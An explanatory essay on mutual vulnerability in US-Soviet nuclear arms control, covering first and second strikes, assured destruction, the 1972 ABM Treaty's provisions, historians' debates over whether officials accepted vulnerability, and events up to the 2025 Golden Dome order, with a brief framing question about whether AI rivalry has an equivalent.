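# Mutual vulnerability in nuclear arms control, and whether AI has an equivalent

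## How nuclear retaliation makes both sides vulnerable, and what the 1972 treaty limited

Mutual vulnerability means that each of two rivals can do unacceptable harm to the other, even if the other attacks first. The United States and the Soviet Union became mutually vulnerable during the Cold War because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles and so left each country open to the other's retaliation. Many writers on arms control hold that this shared vulnerability made limits on nuclear forces possible. Some add that artificial intelligence offers no such basis for limits, because each side can hope for a decisive lead.

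### First strikes, second strikes and damage limitation

A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the opponent has used nuclear weapons. A second strike is the retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons and their command system would survive a first strike for it to retaliate.

In RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter claimed the distinction as his own invention and complained that such terms "bristle with ambiguities" even for professionals. One example is "first-strike capability". Any nuclear state can shoot first, but strategists usually use the phrase to mean the ability to shoot first and escape unacceptable retaliation, which is much harder. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, used it in this sense in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, where he said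 that the Soviet Union had a powerful nuclear arsenal but not a first-strike capability.

In 1952, months before the first hydrogen bomb test, Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset of RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, studied what such a bomb would do to cities. They concluded that a large exchange against cities "would not fall short of national suicide for both sides", as Burr (2020) recounts in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. But vulnerability is mutual only if each side can still retaliate after being attacked. A bomber parked on a known airfield can be destroyed before it takes off, and a state whose whole force is exposed in this way can be disarmed. A US Navy study from the 1950s, which Burr reproduces, found that a nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher assured of survival when deployed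 in small numbers.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US Strategic Air Command in the 1950s, considered it most important. In a speech that Burr summarises, LeMay argued that the public feared for its cities, while professional soldiers feared losing the means to deliver their weapons. His plans called for immediately attacking 954 targets, including bomber bases, weapons stores and control centres.

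Counterforce is one means of damage limitation, which is anything a state does to reduce the harm an opponent's nuclear weapons would cause. McNamara described it alongside other means in a December 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. Offensive forces can hit enemy missiles and bombers before they leave the ground, area defences can destroy some of those that are launched, terminal defences can shoot at warheads close to their targets, and shelters can protect people from warheads that land. McNamara compared the combination to a series of sieves, each stopping some of the incoming weapons. He also warned that a very good defence of one kind is worth little by itself, because Soviet land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers could each do severe damage alone. A defence that stopped only bombers, for example,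 would leave the country exposed to missiles.

Two kinds of stability follow from these ideas. Crisis stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a reason to build more weapons because the other might gain from building more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a theory in which accurate, fast-striking missiles and effective missile defences threaten both kinds of stability, because each puts the opponent's retaliation in doubt. A government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits has a reason to use them early. Theorists of this school therefore consider an anti-missile shield destabilising, although it harms nobody by itself, and a submarine full of city-destroying missiles stabilising.

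Some scholars whom Maurer cites doubt the theory because they deny that weapons divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising kinds, or that governments can tell which kind a rival is buying. Others think nuclear weapons deter so strongly on their own that the exact balance of forces hardly matters. If these critics are right, limits on defences did less for peace than the theory implies, though even a very strong deterrent needs some retaliation to get through.

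### How much retaliation was enough

In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as viable societies even after a well-executed surprise attack. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required. He wrote that it seemed reasonable to assume that losing 25 per cent of its population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity would end the Soviet Union as a national society, and that this prospect should deter it.

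The level of destruction US officials required changed from year to year. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, by the budget director, Kermit Gordon, reports that in November 1963 McNamara asked for the ability to destroy 150 cities, 30 per cent of the population (68 million deaths), half of industry, and the Soviet government and military controls. By the later 1960s officials were using 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, takes these later figures from Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's analysts. They estimated that a hundred delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would raise the shares to 21 and 72 per cent, and each warhead beyond that would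 add less destruction than the one before.

So the criterion was set near the point where more warheads would add little destruction, which made it a budget rule as well as a theory of deterrence. McNamara told Johnson that once the forces could meet it, any further increase in offensive forces had to be justified by how much it would limit damage to the United States. The criterion was useful in arguments with the armed services, which wanted more of nearly everything. It is weaker as evidence of how much destruction Soviet leaders would have found unacceptable, which may have been much less.

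McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" described what the United States could do to its enemies. According to *In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001), Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic who intensely disliked the posture, added "mutual" in a 1969 *New York Times* article so that the initials spelled MAD. Mutual assured destruction began as a joke but is now the ordinary name for mutual vulnerability between two states that both have a second-strike capability. Writers often use it for a policy as well, which can confuse readers.

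### Why a weak defence can look threatening

A hypothetical example illustrates the link between missile defence and a first strike. Country A has 400 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the warhead it is fired at. Country B has 1,000 warheads.

Suppose first that B launches all 1,000 warheads. A can fire one interceptor at each of 400 and has none left for the other 600. The interceptors destroy about 200 warheads and about 800 arrive, so the system gives A's cities almost no protection.

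Now suppose A strikes first and destroys 900 of B's warheads on the ground. B retaliates with the remaining 100, and A can fire four interceptors at each. A warhead gets through only if all four miss. Each interceptor has a one-half chance of missing, so the chance that all four miss is one in sixteen, and about 6 warheads arrive.

| Warheads B launches | Interceptors for each warhead | Chance that a warhead gets through | Warheads that arrive |
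|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one for 400 of them, none for 600 | 80% on average | 800 |
| 400 | one | 50% | 200 |
| 200 | two | 25% | 50 |
| 100 | four | about 6% | about 6 |

The same 400 interceptors stop a fifth of the full attack and about 94 per cent of the reduced one. By Enthoven and Smith's estimate, 100 one-megaton warheads arriving on Soviet soil would have come near McNamara's criterion. Six would have fallen far short of it, though they would have been terrible for six cities. A needs both the first strike and the interceptors to reduce the retaliation this far. The first strike alone leaves 100 warheads to arrive, and the interceptors alone leave 800.

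The system's poor performance against a full attack therefore does little to reassure B's planners. In a crisis, they can expect about 800 warheads to arrive if they launch now and about 6 if they wait and A attacks. A's planners can work out that B is under this pressure, which gives them a reason to attack first. Crisis stability is lost, even if neither side wants a war. Arms-race stability is lost too. If a tenth of B's force survives however large that force is, B needs roughly 2,700 warheads to be confident that 100 will arrive, compared with 1,000 if A had no interceptors.

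The result in this example depends heavily on how many warheads survive the first strike. If 300 survive instead of 100, A can fire two interceptors at 100 of them and one at each of the other 200, and about 125 get through, more than enough to devastate A. Destroying nine-tenths of a large nuclear force is very hard, especially when part of it is at sea. The example also assumes, generously, that one interceptor miss does not make another more likely and that A can tell warheads from decoys.

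American planners reasoned the same way. In his late-1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara recalled that the original Nike-Zeus system, the US Army's first anti-missile project, was to fire three interceptors at each attacking missile. He advised against using its successor, Nike-X, to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He argued that the Soviet Union needed an assured-destruction force as much as the United States did and would add missiles until it had restored one, after which the United States "would be no better off than we were before". Two years earlier, he had judged that the Soviet Union could offset an American defence for substantially less than the defence would cost.

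He also feared the combination in Soviet hands. Another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of 1966, on the forces planned for 1968 to 1972, describes the worst case worth preparing for as a Soviet Union with an extensive missile defence and several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles. The warheads would destroy part of the American force, and the defence would intercept some of the missiles that survived.

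Caution on each side makes the problem worse. McNamara estimated in that memorandum that the Soviet forces of 1971 would kill 28 per cent of Americans even if the United States struck first. He then repeated the estimate for a Soviet Union that had invested in multiple warheads and defences, counting "with extreme conservatism, as a Soviet planner might do", and got less than 10 per cent. The two estimates assume somewhat different forces, so caution does not explain the whole gap, but it helps explain how Moscow could doubt a force that Washington considered ample. McNamara observed that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs.

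### What the treaty prohibited

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May, and it entered into force on 3 October. In Article I, which contains the main undertaking, each party agreed not to deploy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to defend its country's territory and not to provide a base for such a defence. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight, and lists its parts at the time as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

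Article III makes two exceptions, allowing each country to defend one area around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental missiles, each with a radius of 150 kilometres. Each area could hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Radars around a capital had to fit within six complexes, each no more than three kilometres across. A silo field could have two large phased-array radars and eighteen smaller radars. Phased-array radars steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once.

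The two exceptions affect retaliation differently. Missile defenses around a capital protect people and government, while defenses around silos help missiles survive a first strike and so can strengthen the second-strike capability of the country that builds them. McNamara had made this distinction in the Nike-X memorandum, where he estimated that a limited system might save 200 to 300 American missiles from a heavy Soviet attack in the mid to late 1970s.

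The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974), signed on 3 July 1974 and in force from 24 May 1976, cut the number of areas each party could defend from two to one. The United States kept its right to defend a silo field and the Soviet Union its right to defend Moscow, and each could switch to the other kind of site once. In the illustrative example, A now has 100 interceptors in one place. If B aims all 100 of its surviving warheads at that place, about 50 arrive, but if B aims them at other cities, the interceptors stop none.

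Article V kept the parties from evading the limit on fixed sites. They agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. They also could not build launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time, or systems for rapid reloading. Without these bans, limiting the number of launchers would have done little to limit either side's defenses. American intelligence had already tried to estimate how fast the Soviet system around Moscow could reload. McNamara reported a figure of 10 to 30 minutes, perhaps too slow to matter in a single engagement.

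To prevent disguised missile defences, Article VI barred the parties from giving missiles, launchers or radars built for other purposes the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing them for that role. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outwards. Such rules addressed a practical problem that American agencies had faced in 1966, when they could not agree whether a second Soviet system, which they called Tallinn, was for shooting down bombers or missiles. According to the intelligence estimate that McNamara quoted to Johnson, Tallinn could defend wide areas against missiles only if its interceptors were good enough and large radars elsewhere fed them data.

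Other articles allowed each country up to 15 launchers in total at its test ranges (IV) and modernisation within the limits (VII). Neither country could transfer ABM systems to other states or deploy them abroad (IX).

Article XII relies on each party's "national technical means" for verification, which in practice meant satellites and other remote surveillance. The parties agreed not to interfere with each other's means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The treaty provides for no inspectors on the ground, and could do without them because it limits large, fixed objects that are hard to hide from the air. Under Article XIII, the parties took questions about compliance to a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could also exchange information voluntarily and consider amendments.

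Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets either party leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice under this article on 13 December 2001 and withdrew on 13 June 2002, as the Atomic Archive recounts in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

The treaty and its protocol do not mention mutual assured destruction or use the words "deterrence", "retaliation" or "vulnerability". The preamble presents limits on missile defences as a substantial factor in curbing the race in offensive arms, and as a way to lower the risk of nuclear war. These are the claims of arms-race and crisis stability, but the text contains no promise by either government to remain vulnerable. Evidence of the negotiators' motives has to come from other sources.

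### The route left open

The treaty does not limit offensive missiles or warheads. Article XI only commits the parties to continue negotiating about them. Both sides could therefore still pursue counterforce, the targeting of the other's nuclear forces, and technology was making it more feasible.

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile send several warheads to separate targets. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker needs at least one missile for every silo it hopes to destroy. With MIRVs, a single missile can threaten several silos, each of which may hold a missile with several warheads, so the side that shoots first can destroy more weapons than it uses. In McNamara's worst case, the Soviet Union would have 150 large missiles with six warheads each by fiscal year 1973, or 900 warheads against a planned American force of 1,000 Minuteman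 missiles in silos.

MIRVs also had a use in retaliation, since several warheads on each missile could overwhelm a defence. McNamara recommended them for American forces partly to counter Soviet interceptors. The documents Burr collected include proposals to ban MIRVs, all of which failed.

The 1972 treaty banned territorial missile defence but did not limit counterforce weapons, which are aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. In his memorandum on the forces for 1968 to 1972, McNamara was fairly calm about accurate Soviet MIRVs without an extensive Soviet defence, because American submarines would survive and most of their warheads would reach their targets. He worried more about the two together. On that reasoning, the ban made counterforce weapons much less valuable. But each side still had an incentive to aim at the other's silos and still feared losing its own.

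### Vulnerability as fact, belief, policy and rule

A statement that two countries "accepted mutual vulnerability" can mean four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A country is vulnerable to nuclear retaliation if enough enemy warheads would survive its first strike, reach their targets and do unacceptable harm. This depends on physics and engineering, whatever anyone thinks or has signed. In 1964 McNamara judged that the United States could come nowhere near perfect protection for its people, even if it struck first. He could have been mistaken about whether the country was in fact this vulnerable.

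Vulnerability as a belief is what leaders and planners think about whether each side is vulnerable. They act on this belief in a crisis, and it can be wrong in either direction. A state with a secure force may fear that it has none, as country B might if its planners overrate A's interceptors. A state may also feel safe behind a shield that would fail.

Accepting vulnerability as a policy means deciding not to try to escape it. A leader can recognise the vulnerability without accepting it, as LeMay did when he wanted forces that could win a nuclear war he knew would be destructive. Leaders can also accept vulnerability to different degrees and for different reasons. McNamara rejected a programme meant to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest Soviet attack because it would be very expensive and probably infeasible, but he continued to consider smaller measures to limit damage.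 A policy accepted for those reasons may not last if a cheaper defence appears.

A treaty can make vulnerability a rule by legally limiting the means of escaping it. Article I of the ABM Treaty does this only in part. It covers defences but not counterforce, so a government can comply fully while spending heavily on missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's silos. Even without a treaty, a government can leave its opponent's ability to retaliate intact for decades because it sees no way to remove it.

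## Whether nuclear arms control really rested on accepting vulnerability

According to the usual history of nuclear arms control, American strategists concluded in the early 1960s that each side would be safer if the other could always retaliate, McNamara took the idea to the Soviets, and the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty. Over the past decade, historians using declassified American records have disputed most of this account. They have found officials who disliked vulnerability, hoped to escape it, and supported the treaty for other reasons. If these historians are right, rivals in AI may be able to agree on limits without first accepting vulnerability.

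### The standard account at its strongest

The theory goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) explains their argument before criticising how governments used it. Schelling and Halperin argued that because a first strike could destroy so many weapons on the ground, both sides kept their forces ready to go first or to be "a close second". The danger was that one government, expecting the other to attack, would start a war that neither wanted.

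Their remedy was to make it safer for each side to hold its fire. Governments could agree to buy weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack, to limit the accuracy of missiles that threatened other missiles, and to ban defences that could stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike. Even bitter enemies could use this scheme without goodwill, since each side is safer when the other has no cause to fire early. American supporters of arms control relied on it heavily from the late 1960s.

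McNamara put the case to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in June 1967, when Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson told Kosygin that he had held off authorising a full missile defence so that the two governments could talk first, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Over lunch, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real problem, and he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defences. Kosygin also insisted that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East came first, according to the official summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. The National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

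Kosygin had given a fuller answer in London that February. He told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown, that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulated the other side's offensive weapons, but he rejected the conclusion that defences should be limited. He called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy", a philosophy of killing people as cheaply as possible, and suggested that mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences. This account comes from the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), which consists of an American official's notes from a British record, so some of the wording may have changed. Kosygin may also have been posturing for the British ministers. Still, he accepted McNamara's point that defences stimulate offensive weapons but refused to treat vulnerability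 as desirable, and those positions are compatible.

McNamara made his argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that if the United States deployed a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would be "strongly motivated" to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out, which he called the action-reaction phenomenon. American planning already worked in much the same way. In the same speech, McNamara insisted on conservative estimates of Soviet forces and on preparing for "a worst plausible case". His later article *Long Road to Reykjavik* gives an example. When the Soviets began building a missile defence around Moscow, his department assumed that they would extend it across the whole country, an assumption he came to think reasonable "but perhaps incorrect". The Americans developed MIRVs partly to defeat this nationwide system, which the Soviets never built.

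In the same San Francisco speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence against China after all. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records his assurance that this made an agreement with Moscow no less urgent. *Time* reported that critics attacked the "thin" shield as far too little and as much too much. Halperin's later study of the politics of the decision, *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, called the speech the most puzzling event of the episode. American leaders were prepared to remain vulnerable to Soviet retaliation, which they could not prevent, but not to China, whose small force they thought they could stop.

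The 1972 agreements fit the theory fairly well. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* links limits on defences to the race in offensive arms. A narrative published with the treaty goes further than the treaty's own words, and describes each country as leaving "unchallenged" the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through. On 9 May 1972, the head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith, formally stated that later talks should reduce "threats to the survivability of our respective strategic retaliatory forces". By saying "respective", Smith put the American government on record as wanting Soviet retaliatory forces to survive along with its own.

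Nixon and Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972, the same day as the treaty. It barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the number of missile launchers on submarines. Secretary of State William Rogers listed the limits in his 10 June letter to Nixon, published by the State Department (1972).

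| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, finished or in construction, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without giving up older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Upper limit on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Upper limit on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. Supporters of the standard account can reasonably argue that this link reflects their theory. A government whose adversary has no nationwide missile defense has less need for extra missiles to overwhelm one, so it can accept a limit on its launchers.

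Smith also warned in his statement that if the two countries had not agreed on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy, which would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. No such agreement had been reached when the five years ended in 1977. The United States stayed in the treaty anyway, and at the treaty's first review that autumn it joined the Soviet Union in finding that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment. By then, at least, the United States valued the limits on defences even without the offensive limits it had wanted in return.

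### What American officials wanted from the treaty

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives a more complicated account of how the ABM Treaty came about. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and military lobbies want disarmament. People who blame particular kinds of weapon want stability, in Schelling and Halperin's sense. People who blame particular states want advantage, meaning agreements that keep the more peaceful side, usually their own, ahead. Maurer argues that the treaty came to serve all three purposes. Officials in the Nixon administration argued over whether it should serve stability or advantage, and supporters of disarmament embraced it mostly in the 1980s.

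Nixon took office in 1969 committed to building some kind of missile defence. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American leads in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing would eventually let the United States build a far better system than the Soviets could. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites across the country. Rogers and Smith thought any such deployment would upset the balance with Moscow and wanted a ban as soon as possible. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted some of both. He told Nixon in May that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

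Congress settled the matter for Laird and Packard. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. By the autumn the two men had concluded that they would not get their twelve sites any time soon. The first phase authorised only two. If a treaty held the Soviets to the same number, the United States would give up nothing it was likely to build, so the Pentagon began to promote low limits. It now agreed on this with officials who thought missile defence dangerous in itself. The American proposals of April 1970 allowed each side one or two sites, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

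The Pentagon's next moves are good evidence that it had not accepted mutual vulnerability in principle, because it reopened the terms each time Congress seemed more willing to pay for defences. In the summer of 1970 senators showed some interest in funding defences around missile fields in the Midwest. Laird and Packard regretted the April offer, and in 1971 their department began demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. The delegations argued over this for most of a year, with the Americans retreating to two for one and the Soviets holding out for equal numbers. The Pentagon then proposed putting thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos, covering every silo, while Soviet defences would still be confined to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they had decided that the Soviets would never agree to unequal limits.

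This evidence calls for caution, however, because four sites around missile silos could have strengthened America's ability to retaliate without much weakening the Soviet Union's. Schelling and Halperin might even have approved of them. But their theory does not support the four-to-one ratio, or the hope of many in the Pentagon that Safeguard would be the first step towards a much more capable system.

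Officials who sought advantage also shaped the treaty's details. They opposed a complete ban because it would have ended their test programme, and accepted a treaty that was harder to verify instead. They kept the freedom to research new kinds of defence and insisted on the withdrawal clause, which Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. In Maurer's account, the two American camps could compromise because they were thinking about different periods. Smith and Rogers got immediate limits, which they hoped would be permanent, while Laird and Packard got a pause in Soviet deployment, during which American technology could improve and Congress might change its mind.

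Defenders of the standard account can still point to the Senate vote. Maurer himself notes that by the late 1960s experts and much of the public were condemning missile defence as destabilising. Some of the senators who voted against Safeguard probably shared this view, while others disliked the cost or distrusted the military. To the extent that the fear of destabilisation won votes, it helped to shape the treaty, even though it never convinced Laird, who ran the Pentagon.

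There is much less evidence about the Soviet side. Maurer calls it limited and mixed, and finds some reason to think that Soviet leaders also kept seeking a margin of superiority. Nobody has shown what changed between Kosygin's outburst in 1967 and Moscow's quick agreement in 1970. Soviet leaders may have come to accept McNamara's reasoning, or they may have feared American electronics for the same reasons Laird admired them.

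### Competition inside the limits

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Rogers wrote in his letter that the United States could go on converting its launchers for the Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, which carried MIRVs. Cameron points out that the Americans put MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Soviets followed on land in 1974 and at sea only in 1979. So the agreement froze the Soviet lead in launchers without restricting MIRVs, in which the United States was ahead.

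Schelling saw that this made things worse by his own standard. A cap on launchers limits the number of targets, while MIRVs increase the number of warheads available to hit them. With three warheads on each of its 1,054 ICBMs, the United States would have had about 3,160 warheads for 1,618 Soviet launchers, or nearly two for each, compared with fewer than one for each if its missiles had carried single warheads. In this respect the agreement helped create the first-strike incentive that Schelling and Halperin had wanted arms control to remove.

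By 1980, according to American estimates that Cameron cites, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 per cent on submarines, while the United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and 50 per cent on submarines. An attack on silos therefore threatened most of the Soviet force and about a quarter of the American one. Yet from the mid-1970s American officials discussed strategic stability almost entirely in terms of the danger to their own silos. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, popularised this view in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, and President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, defended a new missile that could destroy Soviet silos as "conducive to stability".

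Cameron writes mainly about START I, which followed in 1991 and made large cuts in warheads and in the missiles and bombers that carried them. Its preamble describes strengthening strategic stability as in the interests of both countries, and historians have generally accepted this. He argues that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. The Soviets wanted limits on accurate American missiles and on missile defence, so that they could still retaliate after an American first strike. The Reagan and Bush administrations wanted cuts in heavy Soviet ICBMs and freedom for their own advanced weapons, and they largely got both. Cameron had described an earlier gap of this kind in his book *The Double Game*, which contrasts what American presidents believed about missile defence with what they told the public. He notes that Nixon privately doubted the idea of stability through mutual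 vulnerability and never mentioned it in his speeches on the arms talks.

By the 1980s, Moscow was defending the doctrine that Kosygin had called misanthropic. Soviet leaders' position in the race had probably changed more than their philosophy. Mutual vulnerability is much more attractive to a government when it fears its rival is about to escape it than when it expects to escape first.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a study of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, challenges the theory of the nuclear revolution. The theory holds that once two states can each survive a first strike and retaliate, further competition between them is pointless. Yet the superpowers competed hard in the 1970s. After reading some 20,000 pages of documents, Green concludes that civilian leaders chose to compete because they thought the nuclear balance was delicate and that competition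 could be worthwhile. He rejects the usual explanation, which blames generals and arms manufacturers.

The balance was delicate partly because small improvements in accuracy or detection might cast doubt on whether a retaliatory force would survive. Leaders also doubted that their opponents shared their view of nuclear war. A 1975 American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviets probably expected their civil defences to preserve a political and economic leadership and help the Soviet Union survive as a nation. Leaders considered their own political systems too. American leaders feared that Congress would not pay for as many missiles as Moscow could build, so they used arms control to cap numbers and competed on quality instead. In the 1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive because they made verification harder.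 Fiona Cunningham recounts the exchange in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a collection of reviews of Green's book.

In *Book Review Roundtable*, another set of reviews, edited by Mahnken, the political scientist Scott Sagan agrees that the American government never fully accepted that it should leave its people vulnerable or give up counterforce for the sake of stability. But he thinks Green overstates the power of civilian leaders. In 1974 the White House told military planners to prepare options that would spare Soviet cities. Officials discovered in the 1980s that the planners had defined "city" in a way that meant these attacks would have destroyed the cities anyway. What presidents accepted or rejected may therefore have affected the war plans less than either theory assumes.

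### Vulnerability as a fact that nobody had to like

Robert Jervis, one of the main theorists of the nuclear revolution, answered this kind of evidence long before Green wrote. He started from the premise, which Green quotes, that "No one can win an all-out nuclear war." On this view, mutual vulnerability is a fact whatever policy governments adopt. Leaders could order more accurate missiles, hope for missile shields and refuse to call themselves vulnerable, but none of this would have saved their cities. The documents that Green and Maurer found would then show that officials struggled against mutual vulnerability, but not that they could escape it.

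Green argues that mutual vulnerability survived in part because both sides spent heavily to preserve it, since a state whose rival keeps improving its weapons has to keep improving its own to retain a second strike. Cunningham finds this convincing and calls maintaining mutual assured destruction "a policy choice based on a delicate fact". In the same roundtable, the political scientist Charles Glaser disagrees. He thinks the balance was sturdier than Green claims, and he doubts that any real advantage exists once both sides have large forces. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, complains that Green refutes a straw-man version of the theory.

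The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are explaining different things. Mutual vulnerability, which Jervis treats as a fact, explains why neither superpower launched a first strike and why no president or general secretary behaved as though he could win without heavy losses. Green does not contest this and, as Cunningham points out, does not challenge the claim that nuclear advantages do not decide the outcome of crises. But vulnerability constrained both governments continuously from the 1960s onwards, so it cannot explain why they agreed on limits in 1972 rather than 1967, or why they capped launchers but not warheads. Explaining those choices requires looking at Congress, budgets, and the technology each government expected to have in ten years.

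### The record since 1983

Later history allows a rough test of what limits on nuclear forces depended on. If they depended on both sides accepting vulnerability, they should have broken down when one side openly rejected it. If they depended on both sides being vulnerable, whether or not they accepted it, they should have lasted as long as defences could not stop a large retaliation. If they depended on each side hoping to gain an advantage, they should have ended when one side no longer saw any benefit.

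President Reagan openly rejected vulnerability in March 1983, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous reductions, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory. In 1987 they nevertheless signed a treaty eliminating their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START I followed in 1991. Maurer notes that when Reagan left office, the new technologies were still too immature to test or deploy, and the ABM Treaty was still in force. The lack of a working missile shield helped make the two treaties possible.

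By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought missile defence technology was ready and the small missile forces of states such as North Korea gave them a reason to use it. President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty, but Russia refused, and President George W. Bush later gave notice of withdrawal. A few days after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had prohibited, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Maurer sees this as the natural end of the 1972 compromise. The officials who had wanted a pause thought it had served its purpose.

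Limits on offensive weapons survived the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. On 24 May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. In 2010 Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules and provided for inspections. Warhead numbers therefore fell after the limits on defences ended, which is hard to reconcile with any strong claim that offensive limits depended on the ABM Treaty.

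Russia did retaliate for the American withdrawal. The day after it took effect, Moscow abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Of all the limits the two countries negotiated, this was probably the closest to what Schelling and Halperin had recommended. In March 2018, Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as a response to the withdrawal. Governments like to blame their rivals for weapons they wanted anyway, so his account deserves some suspicion. Still, the response he described is what McNamara predicted, although it came about sixteen years after the withdrawal.

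The fact of vulnerability, whether or not either country accepted it, explains much of this period. The defences the United States built after 2002 were small. In 2018 it had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles in Alaska and California. If every one had hit its target, they would have stopped less than 3 per cent of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia. Russia could safely cut its forces because American defences could not yet threaten its retaliation. It worried that later defences might, so New START's preamble acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive arms. Russia declared that the treaty could last only if American defences did not grow substantially. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it recorded its understanding that the treaty imposed almost no limits on those defences. The two countries agreed on warhead numbers while openly disagreeing about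 whether either had a duty to remain vulnerable.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had described their homeland defences as protection against small attacks, and had relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order called for a defence against missiles from "peer" adversaries too. It also called for interceptors in space, which Article V of the ABM Treaty would have banned. The same order promised to guarantee America's own second strike, so the United States would keep its ability to retaliate while trying to reduce everyone else's. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan in May 2025 as deeply destabilising. It is very doubtful that the system could ever stop a full Russian attack, but, as with country A's interceptors, a weak defence can still look threatening.

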